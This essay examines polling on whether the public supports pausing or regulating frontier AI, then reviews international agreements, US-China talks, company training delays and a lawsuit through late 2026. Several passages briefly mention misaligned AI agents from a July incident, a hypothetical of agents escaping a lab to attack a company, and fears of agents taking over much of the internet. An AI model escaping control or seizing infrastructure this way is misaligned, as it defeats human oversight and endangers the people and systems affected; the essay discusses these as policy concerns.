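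Questions that ask whether people agree with a statement tend to exaggerate support, because some respondents agree with almost anything. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) guarded against this by asking people to rate one statement in favour of regulation that slows AI and another against it. It also measured support for slowing down separately from support for a ban. The difference seems to matter to the public, since *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll, concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

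### When voters have to choose

Few polls make people choose between a pause and regulation. The AI Policy Institute did so in June 2026, when it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between three policies, two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording. The "ban", in effect a pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research had proved it safe. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to take safety measures, including ones that prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Under "no regulation", only users would be held responsible for illegal acts.

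Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban as mostly a rejection of unregulated AI. Answers to a parallel question about local data centres fit this reading. When the alternative was data centres without AI rules, 57% would have banned them, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

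However, the poll presented the guardrails as effective. Supporters of a pause doubt that anyone can reliably prevent advanced AI from evading control, and voters who shared this doubt had to turn down an option that promised such prevention. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If no company could show this, the principle would require a pause. Yet at least 61% of voters agreed with the principle but did not choose the ban over guardrails. They may have expected companies to demonstrate control, or not noticed that the two answers could conflict.

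### Speed, safety and China

Several other polls asked people to weigh caution against speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey from spring 2025. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) covers 2,000 adults surveyed for a progressive campaign group. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* gives results from August 2026.

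| Poll | Cautious choice | Faster choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| Demand Progress | More government oversight, even if progress is slower | Faster progress, even with less oversight | 54% to 23% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
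| Rutgers | Regulate strictly because of the risks | Regulate minimally to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

Gallup and Demand Progress asked about almost the same trade-off, but the cautious side did 26 points better in Gallup's poll. Gallup asked about keeping rules and included data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI, while Demand Progress asked about more government. The two polls also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

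Majorities still seem to favor caution when pollsters mention China. A Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 found that most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz adds in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with the trade-off stated. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Respondents supported the standards 55% to 26%, a weaker result than on any of the institute's questions about federal oversight. But the question also included a warning about foreign influence over American companies, so the result can't isolate the effect of mentioning China. A better experiment would mention China to a random half of the respondents and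 change nothing else.

Voters also want the United States to stay ahead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to Gallup's, but for many people the wish to lead is fairly mild. In the September Associated Press poll, about eight in ten gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half to competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

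These questions mostly describe a country slowing down alone. Under a treaty that also bound China, the United States might not have to give up its lead, but it would have to trust inspectors and perhaps let foreign ones into its data centres. Voters might like keeping the lead and dislike the inspections, but a question about "stricter rules" doesn't measure their opinion of either.

### Outside the United States

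Support for some regulation is common elsewhere. In a survey published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries thought AI needed regulation. That figure includes people who want anything from privacy rules to a ban on superintelligence.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI products and services to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Soon after the 2023 open letter, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing surveyed several hundred people in China about it online. About a quarter supported the pause, while about nine in ten wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model in public use. The sample was small and probably unrepresentative, and opinions may have changed since. Still, the preference for rules over a halt resembles the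 American result from June 2026.

An international agreement could limit national sovereignty, for example by requiring inspections of data centres, but most AI polls don't ask about this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulatory options, asks respondents the general question of whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its national sovereignty.

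### Researchers and company staff

AI researchers have been more divided than the public. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Roughly 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. AI has advanced so much since then that the same people might answer quite differently now.

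AI researchers seem less willing than the public to use the law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the views of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public on how governments should treat AI that has subjective experience, such as feelings. Two-thirds of the researchers rejected an outright ban, compared with 41% of the public. Among the public, 66% supported immediate regulation, compared with 41% of the researchers. People might answer differently about AI that is dangerous but has no subjective experience.

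In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 52% of respondents who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share in any group. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. The poll sampled 2,000 adults, so it included few such workers, and most of them probably didn't work at a frontier company.

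Knowing what AI can do and working with it seem to affect people's views of it differently. Among people who did best on the poll's test of current AI abilities, 77% thought the risk of uncontrollable AI was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who did worst. But 46% of people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development. Some of them may have overestimated what they knew, or had a financial interest in the industry.

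The employees of frontier AI companies who signed the July 2026 letter wanted the means to slow AI down, not an immediate halt. Signing was voluntary, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of their colleagues agree, and some who agree may stay silent. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations.

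### Would voters accept the costs?

If the US government tried to regulate AI, it would probably face little public resistance at first. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in June 2026, 80% of adults supported letting the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. Support crosses party lines. More than half of Republicans say AI is moving too fast, although President Trump has opposed slowing it down. He may lose few votes over this, since 39% of adults trust neither party to do better on AI.

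It is harder to tell how firmly people hold these views. Of the 67% who favoured a pause in Verasight's 2025 poll, a little over half did so strongly, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Poll questions that mention slower progress don't usually specify how much people would lose from it. Voters might answer differently if told that a pause could cut share prices by more than a quarter, as one investor's model predicts. A pause would also delay benefits that people value. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

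Support can also weaken when a proposal becomes specific. Public First (2025) found less enthusiasm for enacting particular policies now, and Americans disagreed about whether slowing AI was possible. Many people worry mainly about work. In the Associated Press poll, respondents gave protecting workers about the same priority as keeping AI under human control. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might prefer limits on how employers use existing models, which a pause in training would not provide.

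Opinion could change quickly in either direction. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, pollsters suggested that a crisis might suddenly make AI matter more to voters. They compared AI with abortion, where polls had not shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. A serious AI accident could likewise turn mild support for a pause into a firm demand, but people could turn against a pause if it shrank their pensions.

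## What governments and companies have agreed to so far

A pause or a set of worldwide rules needs governments to agree, whatever voters would accept. Governments have signed several agreements about AI since 2023, but none limits how powerful a model a country may train.

| Agreement | Who joined | Legally binding? | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No | Study of frontier risks |
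| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | No | Capability, at thresholds each company sets for itself |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Yes, for countries that ratify it, once it is in force | Use, mainly by public authorities |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | No | Access to AI, openness, sustainability |
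| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Created by the General Assembly | No | Evidence and discussion |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No | Access to AI and its benefits |
| US-China agreement, September 2026 | The two governments | No | Talks and warnings about incidents |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | No | Companies' internal controls and audits |

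### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there signed a declaration recognising that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but they committed only to studying the danger and continuing to meet. The summit's most lasting result is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the evidence, written for governments.

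The Seoul summit came closest to a pause. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Taken literally, this is a pause triggered by a capability threshold, but each company would choose its own threshold and judge whether its models had reached it.

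About a dozen companies published such policies. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its pledge. The pledge carried no penalty. Anthropic has since replaced its earlier promise to pause on its own with one that depends on what its competitors do.

Governments at Seoul also planned to work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. The United States and Britain refused to sign it for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address national security enough. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed an explicitly voluntary declaration.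 The companies' new promises there were to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

### A human rights treaty and the UN

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Its parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can apply the treaty's duties directly or take other measures with the same aim. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research, and governments need not apply it to national security. A company could therefore train a model of any size without breaching the treaty.

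The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but a party is free to conclude that it doesn't. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

The UN chose to start with evidence from its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research without prescribing policy. Governments will discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary rather than a negotiated agreement. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay, while 117 countries voted in favour.

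The mood at the UN was more anxious by September, after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, by the Future of Life Institute's president, describes the week. The scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

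Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted licensing before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. The declaration on human control was much easier to support than these measures. Xi Jinping has also endorsed human control, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of keeping human judgment in command. Governments would probably disagree more about specific questions, such as whether an AI system may design its successor while engineers watch.

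### Washington and Beijing

Under President Biden, the US and Chinese governments held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the agreements from their first two summits of the year included one to improve communication about AI risks. According to Fudan University (2026), the Beijing summit helped move AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from DigiChina at Stanford, gives a less confident view of what the new channels would achieve.

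On 8 September, Bessent, who led the American side, ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a public event, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank noted that his argument depends on what China would do, so a Chinese offer to cooperate could undermine it. But an American government that didn't want a pause could keep using the argument without ever asking China whether it would agree to one.

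Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue.

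If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, the channel could help keep Beijing from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. A government could keep an embarrassing accident secret without clearly breaking the agreement.

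Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

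Bessent then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is still a rule about use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way of checking compliance. In the same interview, Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

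The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer. It recorded Xi's call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the wider summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. He also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

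### What China has proposed

In its policy documents, China has consistently called for international rules, but not for a halt to AI development. The Global AI Governance Initiative, launched by Xi in October 2023, called for testing AI according to its level of risk and keeping it under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, an obvious reference to American chip controls. A longer action plan in July 2025 proposed shared safety standards, exchange of information about threats, and an international AI cooperation organisation.

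Xi repeated the point about human control when that organisation opened in 2026. In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV around the start of September was more specific, and many analysts took it as Beijing's terms for the coming talks. It called for negotiators to separate real security threats from mere technological competition. It also said the United States should show that any rules would bind American companies too, starting with an investigation and outside audits of firms like Anthropic. It proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm.

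That last proposal comes closer to a limit than anything the two governments have announced. It would be a capability rule, which requires more intrusive inspection than a cap on computing power. China has not said how much access it would allow. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing may still have a selfish reason to negotiate. Chinese leaders probably believe they can control their own labs, so their main worry would be an American company rushing out a model that causes chaos in China. That confidence would also make them reluctant to accept limits at home.

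### Restraint by the companies

Some companies have slowed down without waiting for governments. OpenAI paused model training after the July break-in. Anthropic, which disclosed incidents of its own that month, also paused training on new models, according to the Center for American Progress. Both largely resumed once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. The pauses were short and had a sensible ending condition, but each company decided for itself when it had met it.

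In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought today's models could teach researchers far more, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident might be able to take over much of the internet.

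Amodei (2026) made his proposals more concrete on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. But he wanted a law that would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards, which would in effect impose a pause on the companies it was used against.

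Amodei also proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The rule would cover internal use, which laws on model releases mostly leave out. Researchers would have time to examine each model before it helped build the next, though the company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

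Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, less than a quarter of the shortest wait its chief executive wants in law. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, but smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time.

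Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The six-week delay is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so it is a significant loss if the company doesn't recover most of the time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was still unconvinced by the strategy behind the delay, in which Anthropic tries to lead the industry and raise its safety standards by example. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and thinks its lead spurs others to race.

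Outsiders could verify little of this. Customers cannot see a company postpone a training run the way they can see it withdraw a product. Anthropic announced the delay only after it had begun, and rivals had no earlier public schedule to compare it with. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before, so lying about its plans could at least have exposed it to claims from shareholders.

The best available check is the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They could find out whether a large training run had started or whether staff were using a new model too early. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A competitor would have to trust the evaluators and believe that their access was complete. A foreign government would probably want its own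 inspectors.

The White House has encouraged similar oversight elsewhere. In late September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). OpenAI later proposed common limits on capability, which would also be voluntary unless governments adopted them.

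### Asking a court for a halt

Several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have turned to the courts instead of governments or companies. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

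Unlike a summit pledge, a court order would bind the companies, and judges could punish those that disobeyed. But it would not stop Chinese developers, so a victory would amount to a pause by one country. Unfortunately, the suit may also lead company lawyers to discourage executives from giving warnings that a plaintiff could use as evidence.

### Is a pause unrealistic, or any binding global rule?

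Governments have found it easier to agree on sharing information than on accepting limits. A channel for reporting incidents costs almost nothing, needs no inspectors and leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it wants. A limit would require each government to give up something valuable and to find out whether the other had done the same. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI in global competition.

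Bessent and Amodei treat such obstacles as reasons to set a pause aside. The diplomatic record gives them some support. Neither government has publicly offered to stop training, and even the companies that want to slow down reject a general halt. But the record is nearly as discouraging for binding global rules. At the UN and again in Shenzhen, Trump objected to any global regulation. Governments have not agreed on a list of red lines, and the campaign's deadline is less than a month away. An international licensing system would also need the same two powers to sign, and their inspectors would have more to examine than under a short halt.

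Lasting rules have an advantage over a pause because countries can adopt them one at a time. The EU, China and several American states already have binding laws on AI, whereas no country has imposed a general pause on frontier training. A government that fails to get a treaty can still require its own companies to secure their models and report accidents. This is a good reason to prefer rules for dangers that a country can reduce alone. But when the danger is that a foreign developer builds something uncontrollable, this advantage doesn't make global rules more realistic than a pause.

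Three years of diplomacy are also weak evidence about what governments would do after a serious accident. The American release controls of June 2026 came less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Cold War is a more hopeful precedent for the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But their negotiators had been working on a test ban for years before the crisis made their leaders want one, while the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on training.
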